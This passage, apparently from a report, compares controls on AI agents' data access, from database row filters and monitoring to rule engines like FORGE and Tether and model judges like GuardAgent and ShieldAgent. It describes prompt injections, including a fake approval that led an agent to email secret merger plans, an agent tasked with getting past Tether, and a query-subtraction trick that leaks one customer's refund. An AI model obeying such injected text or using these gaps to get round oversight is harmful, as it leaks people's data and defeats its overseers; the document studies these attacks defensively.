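Databricks enforces access through its Unity Catalog, which supports table permissions, along with row filters and column masks that engineers write as SQL functions. Carroll concedes that a company with only a few rules and tables may need nothing more. He also says that Unity Catalog gives agents standing access through a service account or token, with no way for an agent to use one employee's permissions for a single task. Immuta competes with Databricks on access control, and Carroll notes that Databricks keeps adding features,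 so his comparison could soon be out of date.

Snowflake's *Securing the Agentic Enterprise Starts with the Data* (2026) lists role-based permissions, masking and separate identities for agents, so that an agent's queries can be told apart from a person's. It also lists policies on moving data out of approved environments and approval by several people for highly sensitive operations, two controls that cover more than a single query. Immuta builds on Snowflake's record of which agent is acting, and Carroll says Immuta also uses this record to govern agents' access to data outside Snowflake.

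| Product | Identity behind a query | What the rules can hide | Where they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle Deep Data Security | User, agent or both | Rows, columns, single cells | Data in Oracle's database or queried through it |
| Immuta | Agent acting for a user, under a temporary role | Rows, columns, single cells | Several platforms, through their own controls |
| Snowflake | A separate identity for each agent | Data outside the role's permissions, masked values | Mainly data in Snowflake |
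| Databricks, according to Immuta | Service account or token | Tables, rows, columns | Databricks |

Gartner complains that each supplier's controls work only within its own systems. Immuta partly solves this problem because it can install one rule in several suppliers' databases, but its rules don't cover the mail service in the refund task. None of the four companies reports an independent test. This matters less for a row filter than for an AI guardian, since a customer can test the filter directly. However, it is still unclear how well the supporting tags, tokens and temporary roles work when a company has thousands of tables.

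### Monitoring queries with IBM Guardium

Database activity monitoring can help a security team spot an agent that is behaving oddly within its access limits, which filters and masks can't do. It records who queried which tables and columns, and can raise an alert when a query breaks a policy or departs from the usual pattern. IBM Guardium is a long-established monitoring product.

In June 2026 IBM was offering selected customers a private preview of an extension for AI agents. The extension starts with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and joins three sets of records. Records of Claude's activity show who asked for what, logs from tools and gateways show which tools the agent called, and Guardium's own monitoring shows which data the query touched. Guardium matches the records by details such as user, time, session and tool name, and arranges them in one timeline. For the refund task, the timeline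 might show the employee's request at 10:02:00, the query at 10:02:06 with its 3,000 rows, and the email at 10:02:31.

A timeline like this depends on the details that link the records. If 40 agents query the table through one service account in the same minute, the database's records don't include the user's name, and matching by time alone will attach some queries to the wrong people. Delegated identity therefore helps the monitor as much as the filter. According to Anthropic's *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools*, the interface that Guardium draws on supplies the content of conversations from Claude Enterprise, the product for companies' staff. From the Claude Platform, where developers build their own agents, it supplies events such as logins and configuration changes. On that description, the timeline for a home-made refund agent could also lack the request that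 started it.

IBM has released related features since the preview, but does not appear to have announced a general release of the Claude monitoring. IBM's *Release of Guardium Data Protection 12.2.3*, also from June, adds monitoring of traffic that uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It also adds a rule that can fire when a particular user appears anywhere in the chain of accounts behind a database session, which should help when a shared account hides who is using it. In October, IBM (2026) announced short-lived credentials for agents through HashiCorp Vault, its software for storing passwords and keys. Vault can revoke an agent's access when the agent tries something unauthorised.

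As IBM describes it, the extension produces evidence for audits and investigations, so it is a monitor in Gartner's sense, not a protector.

### Access that depends on purpose

The employee's permissions are the same whether she wants a refund summary or a list of customers to take to her next employer. Purpose-based access tries to separate these cases by making the reason for a request part of the rule:

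```
ON customers
  SHOW card_number WHEN purpose = 'fraud investigation'
```

Immuta offers policies that require a stated purpose for access, and Carroll says that the analyst or the agent supplies it. This requirement deters people somewhat even though nobody checks each claim, because an employee who writes "fraud investigation" when she is only curious leaves a false statement under her name in the log. An agent risks nothing by writing the same thing, and an injected instruction that tells it to fetch card numbers can also tell it which purpose to state. The database can verify that the purpose is on the approved list and that the employee may use it, but not that it is true. Access therefore depends on what someone can persuade the agent to write, which is the weakness that enforcing policy in the data platform was supposed to remove.

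A company can prevent an agent from choosing its own purpose for accessing data. Oracle describes an inventory agent whose role lets it read the tables needed to predict restocking but no customer data. An administrator chose that purpose before the agent started, so injected text can't change it. This works for an agent with one job, but a general assistant may summarise refunds and then help with a fraud case. A purpose broad enough for both tasks would let it read card numbers during either one. The employee could instead select a purpose on a form that the agent can't edit, but she would have to do it for every task, and busy people tend to pick whichever option never blocks their work.

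Other vendors infer the purpose. BigID (2026), which sells data-security software, says its monitoring compares an agent's behaviour with its declared intent and flags departures even when the permissions allow them. Bedrock Data makes a similar claim in Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP* (2026). Its product infers the business reason behind a user's request, judges each action against that reason and the actions before it, and then reviews the whole session. Such a system might flag an agent that fetched names when asked for a refund total, although the row filter would allow the query. Neither announcement gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate. Inferring a purpose from a conversation is also a judgement that may be wrong, unlike comparing two regions, so these products give up the certainty that makes the data platform attractive.

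### Documents and copied indexes

Much of what agents read is in documents, which have no columns to mask. In retrieval-augmented generation, a company typically splits its documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A search program converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and gives them to the model. Unless the search also checks permissions, a question about refunds will return the most relevant passages, even if they come from a confidential legal file.

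The permission check works best before the search ranks its results. Suppose the search returns the ten closest passages and the employee may read only two of them. Removing the forbidden passages afterwards leaves her with two, even if dozens of permitted ones ranked just below. Searching only permitted passages gives her the ten closest that she may read. Oracle applies its policies during retrieval from its own store, and gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant how her pay compares with her colleagues'. The search leaves out the restricted records, so the model never receives them and cannot leak them.

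Permission filtering works only if the search index has the right permissions, and a copied index may have none. When a team exports documents to a separate search tool, the export program may copy the text but not the access lists, which are kept in the original file store. Anyone who can use the tool can then search everything. Copying the lists too solves the problem only until someone's permissions change at the source. Snowflake argues more generally that each extra copy of data gives a company another set of policies to duplicate, monitor and reconcile. It recommends querying data where it is already stored. This is sound advice, though Snowflake also benefits from it because it charges customers to store and query data.

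Salesforce labels files and their contents. According to Krishnaprasad, its platform detects and tags sensitive information as documents arrive, then applies policies to the tags at retrieval. This could help with a memo that contains both a harmless refund total and a customer's card number, where permission on the whole file would release both or neither. The method depends on how well the detector works, and Krishnaprasad gives no figure for how much it misses.

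### Over-broad permissions

A filter enforces whatever permissions the company has granted, including the mistaken ones. Suppose the employee used to work in global finance, moved to European support last year and kept her old role. Oracle's database gives a user with several roles everything that any of them allows. Even with the database applying its policy correctly, her agent's broad query would return all 10,000 rows, and the card numbers too if her old job required them. BigID, which has a commercial interest because it sells access controls, says companies still grant agents broad roles and standing credentials and rarely revisit them. Its claim probably matches the experience of most people who have changed jobs inside a large company.

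The vendors reply that temporary access reduces the damage. Immuta's roles disappear after each task, and Carroll says an employee who needs more access than usual can request an exception that expires automatically. This prevents new permissions from piling up but doesn't correct the old ones, because a temporary role that Immuta derives from the employee's permissions will include her forgotten global access until the task ends.

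A stronger remedy is to give the agent its own limits and return only what both the agent and the employee may see. If the refund agent may read only the region and refund total of European customers, it gets 6,000 values no matter how many old roles the employee has. Immuta considers both sets of permissions, and Carroll says that an agent's permissions can't exceed those of the user it represents. Oracle also supports combined access, but in its example the agent can use data that either set of permissions allows. A sales representative's agent uses her own customers' records plus pricing rules that only the agent may read. This is useful, but it gives the agent information that the representative isn't supposed to have, and she might get it by asking the right question.

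### Inference from permitted queries

Rules that check each query separately can miss what two results reveal together. Suppose a colleague in marketing may see totals for European refunds but no individual's refund. The company also refuses any total that covers fewer than 100 customers. The colleague's agent runs two queries:

```sql
SELECT SUM(refund_total) FROM customers
WHERE region = 'Europe';
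-- 105,000

SELECT SUM(refund_total) FROM customers
WHERE region = 'Europe' AND name <> 'A. Novak';
-- 104,640
```

The totals cover 3,000 and 2,999 customers, both well above the minimum. Subtracting one total from the other shows that Novak received €360, so the agent has obtained a forbidden value even though the database never released one.

People have known about this trick for decades, but agents make it easier. A person is unlikely to type the second query 3,000 times with a different name each time, but an agent with a list of names could do so in minutes. The agent wouldn't need a malicious instruction, since a request to find out which customers account for most of the refunds might be enough.

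Oracle acknowledges that masking can expose patterns through inference, and says that returning blanks reduces the risk. Blanks don't protect totals, because the database calculates those from the real values. Oracle's better answer is a trusted function that reads the protected records, calculates an approved total and returns only that. If the function accepts no conditions, the agent can't request a total that excludes Novak. But this again limits the agent to predefined requests, an inflexibility that Oracle criticises elsewhere in the same brief. The function can also still reveal individual refunds. If the agent calls it on Monday and again on Tuesday, and the company paid one refund in between, the difference between the totals is that customer's refund.

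The company could add random noise of a few hundred euros to each total to obscure a €360 refund, but finance staff need totals that match their accounts. It could also keep a history of each user's queries and reject any new query that overlaps too closely with an earlier one. But the database would then have to check queries as a sequence, and a second user or agent could still submit the query that completes the subtraction. According to Help Net Security, Bedrock Data claims to catch permitted actions that together expose data, but it is unclear from the announcement whether this includes arithmetic on totals.

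### After the database returns the rows

Once the 3,000 rows are in the model's context, filters and masks can't stop the agent from emailing them to the wrong person. The vendors have begun to extend their products beyond the query. Snowflake's policies on data movement are meant to keep sensitive data inside approved environments. Salesforce, according to Krishnaprasad, masks sensitive information before it reaches outside models and prevents their providers from keeping customers' data. In July, IBM launched Guardium Exposure Manager to trace where data came from, how it changed and where it went, across agents, databases and employees' computers. With these additions, the vendors concede that the query is only part of the problem. The additions also require control over what the agent does after the query, which enforcing policy in the database was supposed to make unnecessary.

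## The case for fixed rules on tool calls and data flows

The refund agent still has to make a tool call to email the 3,000 rows to anyone, and a program can check that call against written rules and refuse it.

The main argument for fixed rules is that they hold even when an attacker has fooled the model. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes a test with an agent that could send email and read files at four levels of secrecy. A user asked it to summarise a document about another company. The document contained a fake system update claiming that the head of information security had approved sending top-secret merger plans to an outside auditor. The agent's instructions forbade leaks, but it sent the plans in all five trials. The researchers then put their rule engine, FORGE, between the agent and its tools and ran five trials with each of three configurations. The agent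 tried to email outsiders 17 times, and FORGE blocked every attempt.

This was one attack on a small model, so it is weak evidence of how often such attacks work, but it shows why the rules worked here. FORGE checked the email against security levels and data labels. No claim of approval in the document could change the result, so FORGE didn't have to notice that the update was fake.

Like a row filter, a fixed rule gives the same result every time for the same case, whereas a model judge's results may vary. If the engine blocks an email, an auditor can find and read the rule responsible.

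### Rules on single calls

The simplest rules apply to each tool call separately. Role-based access control allows or denies a call based only on the caller's role. Attribute-based access control can also use facts about the tool, the call's arguments and the circumstances.

To use AgentGuard, which applies attribute-based control, a developer adds about ten lines of code to the agent. A small client program then reports each tool call to the control server before the call runs. For the refund email, the report might contain this (the field names are illustrative):

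```
agent:     refund-assistant
role:      support
trust:     medium
session:   7391
tool:      send_email
to:        j.weber@example.com
earlier:   query_customers
```

A rule can name any of these attributes. One rule might deny email to outside addresses when the agent's role is support, and another might require a person's approval when the agent's trust level is low. The server returns allow, deny or review, and the client carries out that decision. Staff can write the rules in a purpose-built language or fill in forms, and a dashboard shows which rules matched each call. AgentGuard can also refer a call to a language model, but the decision is then no longer fixed.

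*AgentGuard* presents a design and reports no test results. Its claim to cover more risks than other systems rests on a table of features. The table includes Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which is available on GitHub. According to *AgentGuard*, a rival project, the toolkit's rules for checking a tool call after it has run are hard-coded, so a company that wants a new one has to program it. This would matter for controlling access to data, because a query's text doesn't always reveal how much it will return, and a rule that limits an agent to 3,000 rows may have to count them after the query runs.

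Writing rules for single calls is slow, and for some tools nobody could list every acceptable input. *AgentGuardian* gives the example of a trip-recommending agent, whose rules would have to name every destination. The paper's system instead learns the rules from recorded runs of legitimate tasks. It groups similar inputs to each tool and, with help from a language model, turns each group into a text pattern. It also records the normal ranges of values such as the time of day and input length, and the order in which the agent used its tools. After that, a call must match a pattern, fall within the ranges and follow a recorded order. The language model plays no part in applying the patterns.

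One learned policy in *AgentGuardian* lets a research agent read files between 07:33 and 20:25. The paper describes the policy's file pattern as limiting the agent to text files in two folders, but the printed pattern has a third option that matches any path without spaces, so it would also accept `./HR/salaries.txt`. Anyone who can read such patterns can find this error, which is a good argument for readable rules as long as someone reviews them.

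The researchers tested AgentGuardian on two applications. One researches a topic and emails a summary, and the other diagnoses and fixes computer faults. For each, they created 100 legitimate inputs, using 60 for learning and 40 for testing, and added 10 with wrong values or misleading instructions. AgentGuardian caught 18 of the 20 violations and wrongly refused 8 of the 80 legitimate runs, a false alarm rate of 10%. In six more legitimate runs, the model made a mistake, such as inventing a file name, and AgentGuardian flagged it. The researchers reasonably don't count these six as false alarms, but a user would have seen problems in 14 of the 80 runs. With only 20 violations tested, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 70% and 99%. The results don't include the delay that the checks add.

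Learning a policy from recorded runs turns the agent's habits into rules, including bad ones. If the refund agent used a service account during recording and fetched all 10,000 rows each time, the learned policy would treat that as normal. Too few runs also leave the rules too loose. After 10 runs, the pattern for a file-writing tool accepted any text, and it became usefully strict only with 60. But a legitimate task that comes up once a year probably won't appear in 60 runs, so the policy will block it.

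### Two rules for the refund email

A company could protect its refund data with a rule on single calls that bans all email to outside addresses. FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a language that derives new facts from known ones. In simplified Datalog, the ban looks like this:

```
Deny(a) :- SendsEmail(a), OutsideRecipient(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". The engine therefore denies action `a` if it sends an email and the recipient is outside the company. A data-flow rule can limit the ban to emails that follow a look at customer data:

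```
Deny(a) :- SendsEmail(a), OutsideRecipient(a), CustomerData(a).

CustomerData(e) :- ReadsCustomerTable(e).
CustomerData(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), CustomerData(f).
```

The last two lines say that an event carries customer data if it reads the customer table or depends on another event that carries customer data. This definition is recursive, so it works across any number of steps. The email carries customer data because it depends on the model's draft, which depends on the result of a query that read the table.

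| Email | Ban on all outside email | Ban after reading customer data |
|---|---|---|
| Refund summary to a colleague | Allows | Allows |
| Meeting invitation to a supplier, in a new session | Wrongly stops | Allows |
| Meeting invitation to a supplier, after the refund query | Wrongly stops | Wrongly stops |
| Refund summary to an outside accountant named by the employee | Wrongly stops | Wrongly stops |
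| Refund summary to an attacker's address | Stops | Stops |
| Customer list to the wrong colleague | Wrongly allows | Wrongly allows |

Suppose the company's agents send 100 legitimate outside emails a day, and 15 of them follow a customer query (both figures are invented). The first rule stops all 100 and the second stops 15. That is a large improvement, but those 15 include the very email that the employee asked for if her accountant works elsewhere. An exception can fix this:

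```
Deny(a) :- SendsEmail(a), OutsideRecipient(a), CustomerData(a),
           not NamedByUser(a).
```

The accountant now gets the summary because the employee supplied the address. The rule still blocks sending to an address that the agent found in a customer's name field. The exception would also let the agent send the accountant 3,000 card numbers, so the company would still need the column mask in its database.

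### How FORGE records what influenced an action

To apply a rule like the second one, an engine must track what each action depends on. FORGE keeps a graph in which every message, tool call and tool result is a point. It draws an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. When the model writes a message, FORGE draws an arrow to it from every message in the model's context, because it can't determine which ones the model used.

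Before a tool call runs, FORGE traces back and collects everything that led to it. It adds facts about the call itself and the verified identity behind it, then works out what the rules imply. If any rule denies the call, FORGE blocks it, even if another rule allows it. If no rule applies, it follows the default set by the company. The agent receives the reason for a refusal, often with a suggestion for fixing the problem.

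The graph adds little when checking whether a single agent has read customer data in one long conversation, because each new message depends on everything before it. It is more useful when several agents work at once. If one agent queries customer data to summarise refunds while another books a meeting room, a chronological log may show the query before both agents' emails. FORGE's graph connects the query only to the first agent's email, unless the two agents have exchanged messages.

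The graph can also enforce the order of work. In one case study in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, a coding agent could not publish its code until a security scan had passed. A scan from before the latest edit didn't count, because no arrow led from the edit to the scan. The same technique would let a company require a manager's approval after the final draft of an email.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, is a forerunner of these data-flow engines. According to *AgentGuardian*, it separates the agent's trusted plan from untrusted content and limits what the agent may do with each value based on where the value came from.

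### How Tether follows a copied file

Agents that use a command line are harder to supervise, because a single call such as "run this script" can copy files and contact several websites. Tether therefore runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system, records its requests to the operating system and holds back any network traffic. It then translates these records into basic actions, such as read, copy and upload, and checks them against its rules. If the rules permit every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

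Tether also keeps labels from one command to the next. Its example uses a copied server list, but the same applies to customer data. Suppose the refund agent has two files, `customers.csv`, labeled "sensitive", and `report.txt`, labeled "public".

1. The agent uploads `report.txt` to an outside website. The file is public, so Tether allows the upload.
2. The agent copies `customers.csv` over `report.txt`. Tether allows the copy and changes the label of `report.txt` to "sensitive".
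3. The agent uploads `report.txt` again. The command is identical to the first one, but Tether blocks it.

With labels, a single rule that allows only public files to be uploaded is enough. Copying the data to temporary files doesn't help an attacker, because each copy keeps the label. If the agent combines several files, the result gets the strictest of their labels.

Copying a file doesn't put its contents into the model's context, so the agent in this example can still upload other public files. If it had displayed `customers.csv`, the context would have become sensitive, and so would anything the agent wrote afterwards.

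Tether's policies are written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Its researchers used Lean to prove seven statements about their policy, including that no permitted sequence of actions, however long, sends secret data beyond the local network. This is a much stronger assurance than testing, which covers only the sequences that someone thought to try. But the proof is about basic actions such as "copy", so it holds for real commands only if Tether translates them correctly and the operating system's kernel works as it should.

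The researchers checked the translation partly by telling an AI agent to get past Tether. An early version let 40% of the agent's attacks through. Each successful attack revealed a specific gap, such as a failure to recognise a second name for the same file. After two rounds of repairs, no attacks got through.

A more basic limitation for the refund task is that Tether doesn't yet model database queries. It can block a connection to the customer database but can't track individual rows read from it, so it suits an agent that works on exported files better than one that queries the database directly.

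### Security gained and work lost

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* measures how well fixed rules stop attacks and how they affect ordinary tasks. It uses AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the results of tool calls. The researchers ran an agent based on GPT-4o on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs, five times for each kind of protection. In the results below, the agent also had a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

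| Added protection | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Mean run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.9 s |
| A list of permitted tools for each task | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 6.4 s |
| FORGE, with labels on the whole context | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 10.2 s |
| FORGE, with checks on each argument | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 7.7 s |

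The policy that labels the whole context comes from an earlier system, FIDES. It forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content, which makes it hard to answer an email or book a hotel from a web page. The other FORGE policy checks whether the user requested this kind of action and where the address or target came from. It stops about as many attacks and lets the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks. But the agent still completes a quarter fewer ordinary tasks than it does without FORGE. A company would notice that loss every day, while attacks may be rare.

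The list of permitted tools works surprisingly well for such a simple measure. A language model chooses the tools based on the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. The agent loses about half as many ordinary tasks as it does under FORGE's better policy, and most attacks fail because they need a tool that isn't on the list. But the method works poorly for the refund task, because the list would have to include the query and email tools, which are all an attacker needs.

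AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent only attempts the attacker's action. Counting the attempts that FORGE blocked as failed attacks lowers the attack success rate for the policy with checks on each argument from 0.9% to 0.2%. In the remaining attacks, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its answer to the user, which involved no tool call for FORGE to block.

The checks themselves take very little time. In a separate test, the median decision took less than a millisecond, and under a replayed load FORGE made about 24,000 decisions a second. At that rate it could check the 3 million daily calls of the large company imagined earlier in about two minutes. Most of the delay comes after a refusal, when the agent calls the model again to look for another way. FORGE's better policy lengthened the median AgentDojo run by about 6% but the mean by 30%, which suggests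 some runs took much longer.

FORGE raised average task success on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, where three newer models ran under rules that encoded each business's procedures. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, although one of the three models did slightly worse on the airline tasks. When an agent tried to send a refund to the wrong payment method, for example, FORGE refused and explained why, so the agent could correct itself. Agents still succeeded in 108 of the 131 retail runs that included a refusal (82%). On AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, they succeeded in only 36 of 151 such runs (24%) under the better policy. The newer models may explain part of the gap. But an agent can also correct a real mistake once FORGE points it out, whereas it may have no permitted way to finish if FORGE blocks legitimate work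 as a suspected attack.

*Tether* reports even better security, but within a narrower scope. The researchers replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, in which agents administer computers and write software. Tether blocked all 344 attacks whose actions it could model and wrongly flagged 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Replaying recordings can't show how many tasks an agent would have completed after a refusal. The added delay is also unclear, though the researchers say their tracing tool adds significant overhead and slowed the experiments.

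The perfect score excludes runs with background processes or database queries, though Tether could block some of these outright without understanding them. It also excludes attacks that break no rule about data flows, such as a malicious change to code that the agent has permission to edit. The researchers estimate that 28.2% of the runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other require a person or a language model to understand the content. The 4.7% false alarm rate may also be optimistic, because the team refined its policy by running it on benchmark recordings. A company with different tasks should expect more false alarms until it has refined the policy on recordings of its own tasks.

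### Who writes the rules

The policy in *Tether* has 24 rules and lists of exceptions. A language model proposed each version, and the researchers tested it on recorded runs, tried to prove its safety properties, and then repeated the process. They also had to configure the permitted files and websites for each task. They compare this work with the history of SELinux, an access-control system for Linux whose policies took around five years to become practical. FORGE's airline and retail policies each contain several dozen rules to cover the procedures of a single customer-service desk.

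Most companies already have written policies, so an obvious shortcut is to have a language model translate them into rules. FORGE did this five times with the airline's policy and tested each translation on three previously unseen tasks. Two translations did as well as the human-written rules. The worst completed 10 of 15 trials and failed every trial of one cancellation task.

The main cause was a misread condition. The airline requires a reason such as illness only when a customer relies on travel insurance to cancel, but the faulty translation required one for every cancellation. The translation had passed its checks because the recorded examples contained only three attempts to cancel, all of which broke the policy. A rule that refused every cancellation would also have passed, so tests need examples of what a rule should allow. The checks also used the same language model as the translation,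 so a misreading common to both would have gone unnoticed.

Fixed rules also have to be written before the task begins. FORGE doesn't derive a new policy from each request, because the part of the system that has to be dependable would then rely on a language model's interpretation again. If the employee asks for something the rule writers didn't foresee, the default applies, and she may have to wait for someone to write an exception.

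### When labels are missing

Data-flow rules, like Immuta's tag-based masks, fail when a label is missing. Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false, so if a table isn't labeled as containing customer records, the second refund rule allows the email.

A company can reverse the default and allow outside email only when all the data behind it has a "public" label. A missing label then stops legitimate work instead of causing a leak. Whoever sets up Tether makes this choice by picking a default label for every file that no labelling rule covers. A default of "sensitive" is safer but less convenient than "public". Most companies have far more unlabelled files than labelled ones, so this setting may matter more than all 24 rules.

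Arrows can be missing as well as labels. If the refund agent passes its rows to a second agent through a channel that FORGE doesn't record, no arrow connects the second agent's email to the customer table. A blank field can also defeat a rule. FORGE's check on destinations looks for an address that the user or a trusted source didn't supply, so a call with no address would have passed. The researchers added a rule to deny such calls.

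Other labels depend on what a text means. In one of FORGE's case studies, a manager's agent asks an employee's personal agent when the employee is free. A rule forbids the reply to reveal reasons, such as a doctor's appointment, and FORGE uses a language model to check for them. The rule is fixed, but applying it depends on the model's judgment, and the researchers accept that a cleverly worded reply could get through. The exception for the accountant has a similar weakness. The engine can compare two strings of text if the employee types the full address, but if she writes "send it to the usual accountant", the engine needs a trusted address book, or some other program has to work out whom she means.

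### When too much has a label

Data-flow engines err on the side of false alarms rather than leaks, so they treat data as having moved whenever it might have. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether labels the second file as though it contained data from the first. Of its 74 false alarms, 17 involved reads of secret or sensitive files, typically because an agent had searched whole folders. The search opened every file, including those with secrets, and Tether treated the agent as having read them all. Likewise, a refund agent that opens the customer table to check a column name may get the same label as one that has read every row.

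The label on an agent's context in Tether can become stricter but never looser. An agent that works on many things in one long session therefore tends to lose permissions until it can send almost nothing outside. Starting a new session for each task helps, as the supplier's invitation in the table shows. Giving the customer data to a separate agent that has no email tool also helps, although any answer that agent passes back carries the label.

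The usual remedy is declassification, a trusted step that lowers a label. A trusted function like Oracle's, which returns only an approved total, could mark that total as allowed to leave the company. Tether has no such step because its researchers' policy didn't need one, but they say it would be easy to add. The refund task does need one, because its purpose is to turn customer records into a figure that other people may see. Someone at the company has to decide which figures qualify. Labels wouldn't prevent the subtraction that revealed Novak's refund, because each total looks harmless on its own.

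## The case for a language model as the judge

Suppose the employee tells her agent to send the refund figures to "Jana, who's helping with the audit". Jana is a contractor, and the company's handbook lets contractors receive the customer information they need for their assignment. A fixed rule can check Jana's address against a list, but it can't apply the word "need" unless someone has already worked out what an audit of refunds requires. A language model can read the handbook, the request and the draft email, and judge whether Jana needs customers' names.

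The company could try to settle such questions in advance. If it has 200 outside contacts and 30 kinds of task (both figures are invented), the four-column customer table alone gives 24,000 combinations of contact, task and column. A broad rule covers many of them but ignores differences that matter, such as whether Jana is auditing refunds or travel expenses.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why these differences matter. Under this theory, passing on information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting where someone first shared it. Those norms cover the recipient, the form of the information and the reason for passing it on. *Capable but Careless* (2026) applies the theory to agents that nobody has attacked and that are trying to help. They leak information by including more than the task requires. An agent that attaches the whole customer list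 to an email to Jana would make this mistake, and it could still pass every ordinary permission check, because the employee is allowed to read the names and to write to Jana.

Supporters of fixed rules partly accept the case for a language model. Tether estimates that more than a fifth of the runs it studied needed a person or a language model to understand the content. FORGE calls a model to check whether a reply reveals someone's private reasons.

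### How GuardAgent turns a policy into code

Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) presented GuardAgent, which they call the first agent built to safeguard other agents. In their main test, GuardAgent watches EHRAgent, which answers questions about intensive-care patients by writing code that queries ten databases. The access policy is ordinary text that lists the databases and columns open to physicians, nurses and general administrators.

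Suppose a nurse asks a question that requires the medication and diagnosis databases, but nurses may not use the diagnosis database. GuardAgent handles the request as follows.

1. It gathers the policy, a description of EHRAgent, the nurse's question and EHRAgent's log.
2. It retrieves the most similar past case from its memory as a worked example.
3. Its language model writes a plan: identify the roles in the policy, list what a nurse may use, list what EHRAgent used, and compare the two lists.
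4. The model turns the plan into code. It may call only the functions in a toolbox, because otherwise it tends to invent functions that don't exist.
5. An ordinary Python interpreter runs the code. If the code fails, the model gets up to three attempts to repair it.

The generated code does something like this (the column names are illustrative):

```python
allowed = {"medication": ["drug", "dose"]}
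used    = {"medication": ["drug"], "diagnosis": ["condition"]}

for database, columns in used.items():
    for column in columns:
        if column not in allowed.get(database, []):
            deny(database, column)
```

GuardAgent denies the request and names the diagnosis column as the reason. The comparison is deterministic, but a language model filled in both lists, so a mistake in either one produces the same wrong decision every time the comparison runs on those lists.

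The healthcare benchmark, EICU-AC, has 316 examples built from 226 questions. Clinicians decided the permissions with help from ChatGPT, and the correct answer is to allow 154 of the requests and deny 162. Xiang and colleagues compared GuardAgent with a plain model judge that received the same policy and a similar prompt but wrote no code. Their published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Language model | GuardAgent: accuracy | Missed violations | False alarms | Plain judge: accuracy | Missed violations | False alarms |
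|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 98.4% | 5 | 0 | 92.1% | 18 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.4% | 5 | 0 | 92.7% | 19 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.1% | 3 | 0 | 98.4% | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 4 | 0 | 97.5% | 0 | 8 |

Writing code removed every false alarm and prevented some odd mistakes. In the nurse's case, the plain judge added the diagnosis database to the list of what nurses may use and let the request through. The plain judge also confused columns with the same name in different databases. But the advantage was small with Llama 3.3, and with GPT-4 only the plain judge caught every violation. Code helped more with explanations. GPT-4 identified all the forbidden data in 97.5% of violations when it wrote code and in 67.9% when it didn't.

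Xiang and colleagues also tried putting the policy into EHRAgent's own instructions, without a guardian. With GPT-4, EHRAgent then answered only 3.2% of the permitted questions correctly. This is good evidence for keeping the judge separate from the agent, at least with the models of that time.

We can't infer much about Jana's email from these scores, however, because EICU-AC's policy is a list of columns for each role, which a database can enforce exactly without a language model. GuardAgent did worse on a second benchmark, Mind2Web-SC, with accuracy from 83.5% to 93.0%. The benchmark's six rules cover a web agent's actions, and one requires the agent to refuse to rent a car to someone without a driving licence. With GPT-4, GuardAgent struggled most with a rule on films, music and videos, which covered so many situations that the model failed to connect some requests to it.

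Another limit is that GuardAgent checks too late to keep patients' records from EHRAgent. The log it checks includes EHRAgent's final answer, so EHRAgent has already read the records by then. GuardAgent can still keep the answer from the nurse.

### How ShieldAgent extracts rules from documents

GuardAgent starts from a short, well-organized policy, but most companies' rules are in handbooks. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) describes a guardian that starts from long documents such as the EU AI Act or the handbook of the software company GitLab.

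ShieldAgent uses GPT-4o to extract policies, each with its definitions, its scope and a reference to the original passage. The model then rewrites each policy as a logical rule built from true-or-false statements. For example, a handbook's ban on sharing customer details without consent might become "if the agent posts customer details, the customer has consented". Further passes split up vague rules and merge duplicates, and experts can correct the result. ShieldAgent groups the rules by the kind of action they restrict, so it doesn't have to check the rules on deleting files when an agent sends a message.

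When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules and plans how to find out whether each statement is true. It can search the agent's history, ask a model a yes-or-no question or call a content filter. It then runs code to check the rules. A broken rule doesn't automatically block the action. Each rule has a learned weight, because some extracted rules are wrong and treating them all as absolute would cause too many false alarms. ShieldAgent calculates how well the situation fits the weighted rules with the action and without it, and permits the action if

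P(with the action) − P(without the action) ≥ ε

where the company chooses the threshold ε. Raising ε makes the guardian stricter. The weights make ShieldAgent more forgiving of bad rules than FORGE, in which any denial is final, but they also mean that an auditor can't tell from the text of a rule whether it will stop anything.

Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on 960 web tasks with safety risks, in six environments that included a shop, a code repository and customer-management software. They attacked a web agent to produce 3,110 unsafe runs, and people checked the labels. ShieldAgent's accuracy was 90.4% when the attack corrupted the agent's memory and 91.7% when it altered the web pages. Its average false alarm rate was 4.8%. On violations of access restrictions, the category closest to data governance, it scored 92.0% for memory attacks and 95.1% for web page attacks.

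They also ran GuardAgent on the same tasks, and it scored only 81.4% and 84.8%. That is well below its 98% on hospital databases, which suggests that it did so well there largely because the policy was simple.

Guarding a live agent proved harder than labelling recorded runs. Without a guardian, 22.8% of the agent's successful runs in the code-repository tasks complied with policy. ShieldAgent raised this to 50.7%, the largest improvement in any environment, but nearly half still broke a rule.

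### Can newer models make access decisions?

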